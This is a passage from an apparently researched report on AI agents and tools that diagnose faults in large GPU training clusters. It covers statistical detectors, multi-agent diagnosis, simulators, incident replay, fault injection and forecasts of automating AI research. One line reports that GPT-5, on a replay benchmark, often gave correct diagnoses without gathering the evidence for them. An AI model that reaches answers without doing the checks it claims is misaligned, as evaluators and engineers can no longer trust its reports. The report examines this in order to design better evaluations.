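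Methods based on traces did especially badly. They depend on requests passing through many services, but a request to a language model spends nearly all its time inside one component, and a training job has no user requests to trace.

### Comparing nodes that should look alike

In synchronous training, GPUs with the same role do the same work at the same time, so their measurements should be nearly identical, and a GPU whose measurements differ from the rest is suspect. The components of an online service are harder to compare this way because a database and a website, for example, behave differently even when both are healthy.

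Suppose seven of eight GPUs take 50 milliseconds for a layer and the eighth takes 90. The mean is 55 and the standard deviation 14.1. Two common measures of the difference are

coefficient of variation = standard deviation / mean = 0.26
z-score of the slow GPU = (90 − 55) / 14.1 = 2.5.

The first shows how much the GPUs in the group differ, and the second shows which GPU is responsible. Thresholds need care in small groups because a slow GPU also raises the standard deviation. In a group of eight, its z-score can never exceed 2.5, however slow it is, so an agent that applied the common threshold of 3 would never find it.

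The comparison must also use work that each GPU does alone, because a hang, a NaN or a straggler soon affects every rank. If a software bug affects all the GPUs equally, no GPU stands out, and the only useful comparison is with an earlier, healthy run.

These features make the first step, finding the suspect node, easier to automate than in an online service. A short statistical program can do much of it. A language model is more likely to be useful for choosing what to compare and explaining the difference.

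### ARGUS: statistics first, engineers second

In *ARGUS*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe Tencent's system for finding slow components, which relies on this kind of comparison. The system has run for more than six months on a cluster of over 10,000 GPUs. It records the time of every kernel, the time of each phase of a training step and what the Python code is doing, and slows training by less than 2 percent. To make comparison practical, it reduces about 10 MB of kernel records per GPU per step to 2.7 KB, mainly by keeping the count, median and 99th percentile for each group of similar kernels.

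Automatic checks then look for changes in step time, GPUs that are slow in a particular phase, and kernels whose timings differ from those on comparable GPUs. Engineers inspect the detailed records of the few flagged cases and decide on the cause.

In one case, the step time of a job on about 10,000 GPUs rose from 30 to more than 90 seconds. A separate monitoring system had reported a network port failure on one of the affected nodes, so the operators scheduled a network repair. But ARGUS showed that eight GPUs were taking 5.7 times as long as normal on pure arithmetic. Arithmetic doesn't use the network, so the port failure, though real, wasn't the cause of the slowdown. Training returned to normal speed after the operators replaced the affected nodes.

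In another case, on about 4,000 GPUs, none of the automatic checks raised an alarm. One GPU took 173 milliseconds for a piece of the backward pass that took similar GPUs about 92. This difference didn't stand out because the job trained on images of different shapes, which could make normal times vary two- or threefold. The slow GPU didn't stand out in the total time for the forward and backward passes either. That was about 11.2 seconds on every GPU, because the GPUs had to wait for one another to combine gradients. An engineer noticed the slow GPU by looking through a dashboard.

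A third problem came from software, not a faulty machine. Some steps took tens of times longer than usual because the software was compiling new attention kernels during training, and each restart erased the kernels it had already compiled. Engineers found the cause by combining two pieces of evidence, gaps in GPU activity and compilation messages in the logs. Today's agents would probably do well at this kind of analysis.

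Tencent is only exploring such agents. In its preliminary experience, they cut the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to minutes, but Zhou and colleagues give no data. If the claim is right, diagnosing a fault 20 minutes sooner could save about 2,200 GPU-hours, worth around $6,000, on a 10,000-GPU job running at a third of its normal speed. For ARGUS itself, the paper reports five successful cases but not how often it misses faults or raises false alarms.

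### SIGMA: agents that propose a node

A team at Microsoft Research has gone further in designing agents for this work. *SIGMA* (2025) describes the software that ran a cluster of up to 2,144 accelerators of a new type, on which faults were frequent and often undocumented. Three agents work together to find a faulty node:

- The exploration agent proposes a possible cause, such as a network problem.
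- The data analysis agent writes Python code that compares each node with its peers and with its own history.
- The reasoning agent judges the result and either names a node or asks for another hypothesis.

The design then calls for a practical test, in which the software isolates the suspected node and checks whether the job recovers.

In July 2025, a job on 2,048 accelerators stopped after many ranks reported NaN in the loss. The agents first found seven suspicious nodes, then checked older logs and settled on one that had repeatedly logged abnormal messages and had the earliest problems. The team isolated it and reports that this confirmed the diagnosis. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the fault appears. If a NaN came once a day on average and engineers removed the wrong node, the job would still have a 37 percent chance of running for a day without one, and a 5 percent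 chance of running for three days.

According to an appendix, the agents were not yet running online, although the paper's main text presents them as part of the cluster's automatic recovery. Engineers used them offline to help with diagnosis and still decided what to do themselves. The team describes one successful diagnosis but gives no accuracy rate.

The cluster's large improvement in recovery time therefore came from ordinary rules, not from these agents. The average time to resume a job fell from 2.52 hours in March 2025 to 0.16 hours in July. Early on, the largest jobs ran for a median of 2.67 hours between failures. For a job with that interval, the faster recovery would raise the share of time spent running from 51 to 94 percent.

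A second group of agents writes new rules of this kind. One drafts a rule as Python code, another fixes errors in the code, and a third tests it on past incidents and rejects any version less accurate than the last. In under an hour, they produced a rule that distinguishes memory errors caused by faulty hardware from similar errors caused by users' programs. This seems safer than using a language model for live diagnosis, because engineers can test the rule before relying on it, and it then gives the same answer every time. Again, the team describes one successful case but doesn't report an error rate.

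The team did measure two other uses of language models. A chatbot that answers questions about the cluster got 87.8 percent of 90 test questions right, up from 45.6 percent for a simpler version. Language models also suggested two causes of uneven speed that the engineers had not known about: old files filling the host machines' memory, and Python processes pausing at different times to free memory. Fixing both raised average throughput from 85 to 98 percent of its peak. Other teams already knew about the second problem, and Megatron-LM had a setting for it.

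### Letting a model decide whether to restart

SchedMate, a scheduler add-on presented in *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), has the most direct link of these systems between a language model's judgment and an automatic action. When a training job fails, SchedMate finds the first error in the log and uses a language model to classify the cause as an infrastructure fault or a bug in the user's code. It can restart the job automatically after an infrastructure fault, but it sends code bugs to a person. In tests on a 128-GPU cluster and in simulations, SchedMate made jobs finish up to 1.91 times as fast on average. This speedup partly reflects better predictions of job length, so it doesn't measure how often the model diagnoses failures correctly. That accuracy matters most when restarting can't help, as in the series of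 30 failed retries on the Korean cluster.

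## Simulated clusters, replayed records and injected faults as cheap substitutes

Few agents that diagnose training clusters have a published accuracy rate. Testing them on a large cluster is expensive, and evaluators can't choose when a real fault happens. They can avoid much of the cost by simulating a cluster, replaying the telemetry of an old incident, or deliberately causing faults on a few GPUs.

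### Simulators

A training simulator predicts how long a step would take on a cluster the user doesn't have. *ASTRA-sim 3.0* (Won, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the three layers of ASTRA-sim, a widely used open-source simulator. The workload layer holds a graph of the computations and collective operations in a step, including which must finish before others can start. The system layer gives each computation a duration, which comes from measurements or a separate model of the chip (*ASTRA-sim2.0*, 2023), and breaks each collective into small transfers. The network layer calculates how long each transfer takes. The predicted step time is the simulated time at which the last operation finishes.

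In the simplest network model, a transfer takes a fixed latency α plus its size divided by the bandwidth B. A ring all-reduce of S bytes over N GPUs then takes

T = 2(N − 1) × (α + S/(N × B)).

For a 134 MB array on eight GPUs at 225 GB per second, T is 1.06 milliseconds if the latency α is 1 microsecond and 1.11 milliseconds if α is 5 microseconds, so a bad estimate of α hardly matters. For a 64 KB array, the same error changes T almost fivefold.

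*SimAI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba, copies more of the real software. It runs the training framework on one machine with settings that describe a large cluster, skipping all real communication, to produce the list of operations that the real job would perform. It then looks up each computation's duration in a database of GPU measurements. A modified version of NCCL turns each collective into transfers between pairs of GPUs, and a network simulator simulates those transfers packet by packet.

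SimAI's predicted step times differed from real ones by 1.9 percent on average, and by less than 4 percent on 1,024 GPUs. *Charon* (2026) reports similar accuracy for a simulator from ByteDance. Reported errors for ASTRA-sim vary much more. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) found a small error for one large all-to-all, while *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (2026) found large average errors on four hardware platforms.

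| Simulator | Compared with | Error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimAI | Training steps on up to 1,024 GPUs | 1.9% on average | Wang and colleagues |
| Charon | Training on a large GPU cluster | under 3.74% | *Charon* |
| ASTRA-sim | All-to-all with 2 GB messages, 32 accelerators | 4.9% | *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* |
| ASTRA-sim | All-gather with 8 MB messages, 128 A100s | 45.9% | Wang and colleagues |
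| ASTRA-sim | The same on 512 A100s | 530.2% | Wang and colleagues |
| ASTRA-sim, best version | Collectives of many sizes, four platforms | 16% to 52% | *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* |

The worst figures come from developers of rival simulators, and the best comes from a test with a message so large that latency barely affects it. None of these sources reports a test on more than 1,024 GPUs, a sixteenth of Llama 3's cluster. *A Survey of End-to-End Modeling for Distributed DNN Training* (2025) calls validation at scale a key weakness of the field, because few developers have access to thousands of nodes to test a prediction.

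Simulation also takes time. SimAI at first needed more than 24 hours to simulate one GPT-3 training step on 128 GPUs, which real hardware finishes in two seconds. Later changes made it up to 23 times as fast, which would cut the time for that step to about an hour. The real step uses about 20 cents' worth of GPU time, so simulation saves money mainly for people who don't have the cluster.

Simulators suit planning because a planner mostly needs to know which option is better. Alibaba used SimAI to decide how much network bandwidth to buy for each GPU. Doubling it from 200 to 400 gigabits per second made simulated training 19 percent faster on H100s but only 6 percent faster on the weaker H20s, so the company chose 200 for the H20s. Even rough timings can help. In *LM-SimBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulators, shortlists based on measurements from a different type of chip still contained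 the best configuration for a GPU. Other simulators help plan a whole cluster. *AIReSim* (2026) models failures as random events to work out how many spare machines to buy, and Meta's *Enabling AI Network Cross-Layer Design and Operations with Arcadia* (2026) describes a platform that guides the company's network design.

Simulators rarely reproduce bugs, because they leave out what bugs affect. SimAI moves no real data, so it has no gradients to become NaN and no loss to spike. It assumes that every expert in a mixture-of-experts model gets an equal share of tokens and uses average timings, which hides stragglers. Wang and colleagues leave fault simulation to future work. A simulator would reproduce the hangs from the NCCL bug in *Beam Model Technical Report* only if the simulator's developers already knew about the bug and built it in. *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (2026) adds that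 overheating and kernel scheduling are too complex to model accurately, and proposes emulating large runs on a few real GPUs instead.

### Replaying an incident

In a replay, the agent investigates a past incident. It requests logs, metrics or machine state through the tools an engineer would use, and receives the data those tools returned at the time. A replay contains raw telemetry, unlike the written logbooks discussed earlier.

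The most developed example covers cloud services. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built *Cloud-OpsBench* by injecting faults into two applications on a four-node cluster and checking that each had the intended effect. They then ran 12 diagnostic tools on every relevant service, machine and file, and stored the results. A case from the larger application has 1,708 stored responses on average but takes up less than 10 MB, so all 754 cases fit on a laptop. Agents can be tested without a cluster, and every agent sees exactly the same incident, whereas in a live test the same fault can be mild in one run and severe in the next.

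Eleven models correctly identified both the faulty component and the type of fault in an average of 59 percent of cases on one application and 49 percent on the other. The best scores were 78 and 68 percent. In about three cases out of ten, GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis without collecting all the evidence for it. An evaluator can detect this only by recording the agent's queries as well as its answer.

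Training clusters produce far more data. Mycroft, a ByteDance tool that traces collective operations, records about 3 TB a day for a job on 10,000 GPUs. Half an hour of these records takes up a manageable 60 GB or so, but ByteDance deletes them after a day. Anyone who wants to turn an incident into a test has to copy the relevant data before then.

The main limit of replay is that the record has no results for actions nobody took. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a job in which a defective GPU made all ranks hang almost at once without an error message. Engineers tried various tests, but the fault reappeared only after they had trained GPT-2 on several machines for more than six hours. A replay could give an agent the result of that test, but not the result of swapping two machines and running again, which might have found the fault sooner.

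In Cloud-OpsBench, a query outside the stored set returns an error or an empty result. An agent could mistake an empty result for a sign of health, so it would be safer to return a message saying that the data was never recorded. The evaluator can also ask experts to judge the query itself, although they may disagree about unusual ones. Replay is therefore a much better test of an agent's ability to read evidence than of its ability to repair a system, and Wang and colleagues exclude live repair from their benchmark.

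Labelling past failures takes the most work. *Plumbline* (2026) cites a study of 428 failures in training language models, 89.9 percent of which needed manual log analysis. On the Korean cluster in *From Detection to Recovery*, GPU error codes identified both the faulty node and the time in only 10 of 21 failures. All ten were GPU hardware faults, so a test built only from the clearly labelled cases would leave out the software and storage problems where agents might be most useful. Marking schemes also need correcting as people learn more about old incidents. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), a method for building agent tests from telemetry, stores each agent's queries and answers so the evaluator can re-mark them without rerunning the agent.

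### Causing faults on purpose

Fault injection labels each failure with its cause, because the evaluator knows what they broke. To test Mycroft, Deng and colleagues injected seven types of fault that ByteDance had seen in production into a GPT training job. The job ran on 32 A100s in four machines, with tensor parallelism of 8, pipeline parallelism of 2 and data parallelism of 2.

| Injected fault | Clue that identified the source |
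|---|---|
| Network card shut down | Its rank stopped before the others in its data-parallel group |
| Network card's bandwidth limited | The GPU had data ready that the card hadn't sent |
| Slower PCIe link between a GPU and its machine | Its rank always finished last |
| GPU power limited | Its rank always finished last |
| Extra computation on one machine | All eight of its ranks finished late |
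| Extra network traffic | The card had sent data, but confirmations came late |
| Random one-second pauses in NCCL | Its rank started last |

Mycroft finds these clues by counting how many pieces of data the GPU has prepared, how many the network card has sent and how many the receiver has confirmed. If the counts are 40, 25 and 25, the card isn't sending data that is ready, so the card or the receiver may be at fault. If all three are stuck at 25, the GPU has stopped preparing data. To limit the work, Mycroft monitors at most ten ranks continuously and examines the others only when one of those stalls or slows to half its normal speed.

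Mycroft reported faults within 13 seconds of their start and slowed training by less than 1 percent. Nsight, a standard NVIDIA profiler, couldn't identify the machine with the dead network card because it recorded nothing for the operation that never finished. At 15 minutes per fault, testing all seven faults would take 56 GPU-hours and cost at most $170.

Results from production are harder to check. In November and December 2024, Mycroft detected 13,221 interruptions in ByteDance's jobs and ran 1,253 root-cause analyses, of which 705 narrowed the problem to a single network flow. It detected 90 percent of stalls within 15 seconds, and about 60 percent of the analyses took less than 20 seconds. But ByteDance doesn't know the true cause of most interruptions, so Mycroft's error rate there is unknown. The injected faults have known causes, but they came from the same experience as Mycroft's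 rules, which makes them an easy test of those rules. *CCL-D* (2026) has a similar limit, because it reports almost complete coverage only for known slowdowns and hangs. During a year on a 4,000-GPU cluster, its tool found the affected GPUs within six minutes.

Many useful faults need only two GPUs:

| Fault | How to cause it | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Slowed link | Limit the bandwidth between two nodes with one GPU each | Longer steps |
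| Slow GPU | Lower its power limit | Longer steps on both GPUs |
| Killed rank | End one process, or pause it | A crash, or a hang |
| Flipped bit | Change an exponent bit in a gradient before the all-reduce | A jump in the gradient norm, or NaN |
| Mismatched seed | Shuffle the data differently on two data-parallel ranks | A loss that looks normal |

Lowering a power limit, as Scheinert and colleagues did, takes one command with NVIDIA's standard tool. Reproducing bit flips on small models takes little compute. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports 7,664 complete training runs with simulated GPU defects on models of 124 and 355 million parameters.

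The mismatched seed is the hardest of these to notice because the loss still falls. Each rank should take a different half of the same shuffled list. If the lists differ, a given example has a one in four chance of being in neither rank's half, so the model misses about a quarter of the data in each pass and sees another quarter twice.

Other faults need a large cluster to reproduce, such as storage bottlenecks like the Korean team's, slow connection setup, congestion between many switches, and power failures that affect a whole site. Diagnosis also gets harder with scale. With eight GPUs, an agent can read every log and has a 12.5 percent chance of guessing the faulty GPU, but with 10,000 it has to choose which logs to read.

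Real faults also overlap, as the port failure and the slow GPUs did in the Tencent case from Zhou and colleagues. Scheinert and colleagues followed common practice and injected one fault at a time, but an evaluator could add a harmless second one. The evaluator also has to check that each fault took effect, since 46 of the 800 faults that Wang and colleagues planned for Cloud-OpsBench never produced stable symptoms.

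### Agents in these environments so far

Few results exist for language-model agents on training clusters. The clearest example in simulation is the AMD tuning agent from Raina and colleagues, which can try up to 25 sharding plans in each of four rounds. It did slightly worse than a conventional planner when both used the simulator. The closest example for injected faults is a test by Zhang, Jia and colleagues on small reinforcement-learning runs, in which an agent repaired just under half of the faults. These faults were in the training process rather than the hardware.

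No published benchmark seems to let agents query replayed telemetry from a training cluster. *SREGym* (2026) injects faults into live systems for agents to handle, but it covers cloud operations rather than training. Some new environments are designed to keep agents away from the cluster. In *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an agent sends data and settings to a training service and gets a finished model back. Claude Opus 5 used this service to raise a model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 32 to 98 percent without launching a distributed job. If companies give agents such services, the agents can do a lot of research without cluster skills, but someone still has to run the service.

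### A small evaluation that combines all three

An evaluator with 32 H100s in four nodes could test planning, diagnosis and repair separately.

In the planning test, the agent gets 20 simulator runs to find a sharding plan for a 1,024-GPU job. The evaluator compares the agent's best plan with the best of 100 plans simulated in advance, and counts differences below 4 percent as ties because the simulator's error can be that large.

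For diagnosis, the agent investigates 60 recordings from the 32 GPUs, including 20 recordings with no fault. For each one, it must name the faulty component and the cause, or report that nothing is wrong. It earns full marks only if its queries returned the evidence. Each recording takes 15 minutes.

The repair test gives the agent an hour with a live job in each of 15 sessions. Ten sessions contain a fault, including two that also have a harmless second fault, and the other five are healthy. The score is the amount of useful training done in the hour, so restarting a healthy job lowers it.

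| Part | GPU-hours to prepare | GPU-hours per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Planning: 3 simulated jobs | 8, to time kernels | 0 |
| Diagnosis: 60 recordings | 480 | 0 |
| Repair: 15 live sessions | 0 | 480 |

The first agent would use 968 GPU-hours, which cost $2,400 to $2,900, and each later agent would use about half that. The simulations also need a lot of ordinary server time, and the agent's own model costs extra.

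Waiting for natural faults would be far slower. At Llama 3's rate, ten faults would take about 660 days to occur on 32 GPUs and use 507,000 GPU-hours, worth at least $1.27 million. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports 21 faults in three months on about 800 GPUs, including some that only threatened to disrupt work. At that rate, ten faults would take about three years on 32 GPUs.

Fifteen live sessions are too few for a precise score. If an agent succeeded in half of them, its score would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, compared with 13 for the 60 recordings. The evaluator should therefore use the recordings to compare agents and the live sessions to check whether good diagnoses lead to good repairs. If several agents rank in the same order on both, later tests could skip most of the live sessions.

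### Checking the test against real incidents

A high score is useful only if it predicts performance on incidents that nobody planned. One check is to give the test to engineers whose work on real incidents is already on record. If those who find causes quickly on call also do well on the test, it probably measures the right skill. With 12 engineers, the correlation would have to be at least about 0.6 to be statistically significant. Engineers on call face incidents of different difficulty, so it would be fairer to have them all diagnose the same past incidents, which none of them worked on.

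A company could give each agent read-only access during new incidents and save its diagnosis before the engineers reach theirs. It could then confirm the diagnosis by isolating the suspected node, as in *SIGMA*. If an agent solves 80 percent of the injected faults but 40 percent of the real ones, the injected-fault test is too easy or covers the wrong faults. Repeating the comparison with several agents would show whether the test at least ranks them correctly.

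This check needs a large cluster, but it can use one that is already running. At Llama 3's rate, a job on 16,384 GPUs would have ten interruptions in about 31 hours. Most would be routine hardware faults that automation already handles, so collecting enough difficult cases could take months. The companies that run such jobs could do this check at little extra cost, but few others could do it.

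## Will this work be automated early or late?

People disagree about whether agents will take over cluster engineering early, before they can do most other AI research, or late, after they have taken over nearly everything else. The companies that run the largest clusters already use agents on training jobs, and the few accounts they have published of how well this works provide some evidence.

### Why it might happen early

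Models have improved quickly in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. Much of cluster engineering is like coding in that a program can check the results. It can measure a job's speed in a few dozen steps and calculate from the logs how much of the week the cluster spent on useful training. A lab could use either number directly as the reward for training an agent.

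An engineer looking for the cause of a failure mostly reads logs, stack traces, code and charts, and an agent can read all of these at any hour. Keeping one person on call around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs, and Reflection kept two people on call during the Beam runs.

The labs also have a strong motive to automate this work, because a stalled job on 100,000 GPUs wastes $300,000 an hour at $3 per GPU-hour. They also own the incident records, code and telemetry that an outside developer of such agents would lack.

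OpenAI calls debugging a possible early sign of growing research ability, because an agent can do much of it with existing systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that most progress in AI research comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that Claude is already very good at this. Engineers on a large training run spend much of their time doing the same thing.

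Several forecasters expect agents to soon take over AI research as a whole. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their own successors, may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. He quotes Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, warns that if the recent acceleration compounds, a similar extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. These forecasts aren't specifically about clusters, but if they are right, agents would soon do even the last part of the job, and "early" and "late" might be only months apart.

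### Why it might happen late

Agents learn most from problems they can attempt many times, and hard failures in large runs are rare. Llama 3's training run needed significant manual work three times in 54 days, or about 20 times a year. At that rate, one continuous run would take about 50 years to produce a thousand such cases. Developers can create more cases by injecting faults, but only faults that someone has already thought of.

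Mistakes in large training runs also waste a lot of compute. An agent that breaks a small program can try again a second later, but a needless ten-minute restart on 16,384 GPUs wastes about 2,700 GPU-hours. A bad change to the data or the learning rate can waste far more, because days may pass before anyone notices it.

Some of what engineers need to know isn't in any document an agent could read. In the firmware case that Vashishtha describes, the explanation was something another team expected but had not written down. New hardware also brings unfamiliar faults. The jobs on NVIDIA's newest chips had some of the highest publicly recorded failure rates, and many faults on the new accelerators in *SIGMA* were undocumented. But new chips are unfamiliar to people too, so they are a better reason to expect the work to stay hard than to expect people to stay better at it than agents.

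Physical repairs are a weaker obstacle. A technician has to replace a broken cable or circuit board, but the job can usually restart on spare machines during the repair. Training has to wait for a person only when the spares run out or the fault affects the whole site, as Reflection's power problems did.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold back progress. He adds that some better algorithms may emerge only at larger scales, so extra researchers, human or AI, couldn't find them until a lab trained at that scale. Some cluster faults also appear only at larger scales. The Korean team's storage bottleneck appeared at 60 nodes, so agents testing on four nodes would have missed it, however many agents there were.

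Some researchers doubt that agents can yet automate AI research at all. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Owen answers no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

The scarcity of hard failures seems the most serious of these arguments, but it applies mainly to faults that occur only in the largest runs. A big lab also runs many smaller jobs, which fail too.

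### The debugging flag at Anthropic

Anthropic describes one such case in *When AI builds itself*. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the problem, and asked it to work on the live incident. Claude went through the running jobs and changed one environment setting at a time. It traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging flag, reproduced them reliably, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates the same work would normally take two to three days.

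This is the best public example of an agent diagnosing a new fault on a working cluster. Nobody had planted the bug, and Claude worked from the symptom to a confirmed fix. Assuming an eight-hour workday, Claude was 8 to 12 times as fast as a person.

The fault was also unusually well suited to an agent. The upgrade gave the agent a place to start looking, the crashes were obvious, and the agent could reproduce them at will. Most of the jobs must have been small, since even a million chips shared among 20,000 jobs would average only 50 each. If there were 64 settings to check, changing them one at a time could take 64 trials. These would cost very little on small jobs, but on 16,384 GPUs, with a ten-minute restart for each trial, they would use about 175,000 GPU-hours and cost at least $437,000. On a run of that size, an agent would do better to change half the settings at once, then half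 of those that remained, and so on, which would take six trials and cost about $41,000 to $49,000.

Anthropic also chose this incident as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often Claude succeeds. The company sorts coding sessions into four levels of difficulty and places this incident in the hardest, which covers open-ended problems. Claude's success rate at that level was 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did the task without needing correction, so a wrong diagnosis that nobody had noticed by the end of the session could count as a success. The figure also covers all kinds of open-ended coding, and cluster failures may be a small part of that.

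### How GPT-5.6 Sol trained Luna

OpenAI's best-known example involves launching a training job rather than repairing one. In July 2026, the company announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, on its own. (Post-training is the further training that gives a pretrained model particular skills and behavior.) According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a short and rather vague prompt to find the right training configurations, choose suitable GPUs, launch the training script and check that everything was running correctly. OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work.

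Jason Liu, another OpenAI employee, later clarified that most of the training configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol's task was to adapt it to Luna and run the job, not to design the training. Liu still called this "a huge deal" because it would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks.

With the correction, the case is evidence that an agent can set up a real training job at a company with a complicated codebase, which is a large part of a cluster engineer's work. But a smaller model is usually easier to fit into memory, so a sharding plan that worked for Sol gave the agent a good start. The Decoder doesn't report how many GPUs the job used or whether anything failed while it ran, so the agent may have had no faults to diagnose.

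OpenAI also combines several internal tests into an index of how well a model can improve AI systems. The tests include debugging research systems, tuning kernels and training recipes, and improving another model. Sol scored 16.2 points above GPT-5.5 on this index, but the combined score can't show whether the gain came from debugging.

### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

Companies choose which successes to publish, so outside assessments are valuable. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data.

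METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the estimate is 1.9 times for Anthropic's models and 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

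These figures measure how good the finished models are, and METR doesn't give separate estimates for each stage of training. So we can't tell from them whether agents contributed by running clusters better, by writing research code faster or in some other way. The more relevant finding is that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

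*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. One would expect METR to mention cluster engineering if it were about to become a bottleneck, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR considered it.

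Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the bottlenecks, key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and forecasts. The company wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Good methods for running large clusters would be that kind of information, so the lack of public evidence about them is a poor reason to think that agents are doing badly at this work.

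In the public version of an earlier report, Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR used figures found only in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

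*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability update of 20 November, compares tasks whose answers a program can check with tasks that need judgment. Its full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, wasn't surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks.

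Cluster engineering falls partly on each side of this divide. Finding the cause of a strange failure is an open-ended search, but once an agent names a cause, the team can often remove it and see whether the failure stops, a kind of check that isn't possible for a philosophical argument. How soon agents take over each part of the job probably depends on how much time and money it takes to check the result, which varies a great deal among tuning, routine faults, new faults and changes to a live run.

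### Tuning speed

Agents already do much of this work. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how slow the starting code is and doesn't represent the speedup of a real training run. RSIBench-Infra's results on official recipes are a better guide. About two thirds of the runs on those recipes were more than 10 percent faster than the original.

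The compute needed for experiments needn't stop agents from tuning the largest runs. A 15-minute trial on 16,384 GPUs uses about 4,100 GPU-hours, so 20 trials use about 82,000. The 54 recorded days of Llama 3's run used about 21 million GPU-hours, so a plan only 0.4 percent faster would have saved enough in that time to cover all 20 trials.

Early automation would look less likely if agents repeatedly failed to improve recipes that experts had already tuned on thousands of GPUs. There is a hint of this in ATTUNE's results, where the agent gained nothing on one recipe that a vendor had tuned for the same hardware. Early automation would also look less likely if speedups regularly turned out to have harmed the models, because someone would then have to check every change for much longer than it takes to measure its speed.

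### Sorting routine faults

Ordinary software automated most of this work before agents were useful, and the diagnostic tools now running at ByteDance and Tencent use rules and statistics. Agents can handle failures the rules don't cover, such as a restart that keeps failing because a licence has expired, and they can write new rules.

There is some evidence that agents can do repetitive repair work in bulk. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of API errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Those errors were in a customer-facing service, but much of the repetitive repair work on a training cluster is similar.

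A lab could settle the question by publishing how many alerts its agents resolve without waking anyone and how many healthy jobs they restart by mistake. Figures from the first month on a new type of chip would be the most informative, because the old rules fit worst then. If engineers were woken as often during that month as they were before the lab used agents, each new generation of hardware would bring back some of their work.

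### Diagnosing new faults

Agents can now find the cause of many new software faults when they can reproduce the failure with little compute. The debugging flag case is one example, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 78 percent on bugs from OpenAI's own experiments also supports this. There is much less evidence that agents can diagnose intermittent hardware faults or failures that appear only on thousands of GPUs.

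Anthropic has also tested how well models choose the next step of an investigation. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, for instance while investigating why a training run kept crashing. Given only the work up to that point, each model suggested what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time.

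These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. If Mythos Preview scored 20 percent there, it would beat the researcher in half of all moments only if researchers chose badly in 68 percent of them, which seems high for experienced people. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess how they would have turned out. The test therefore supports using an agent for a second opinion when an engineer is stuck, but gives less reason to let it lead the investigation. Stronger models released since April may do better.

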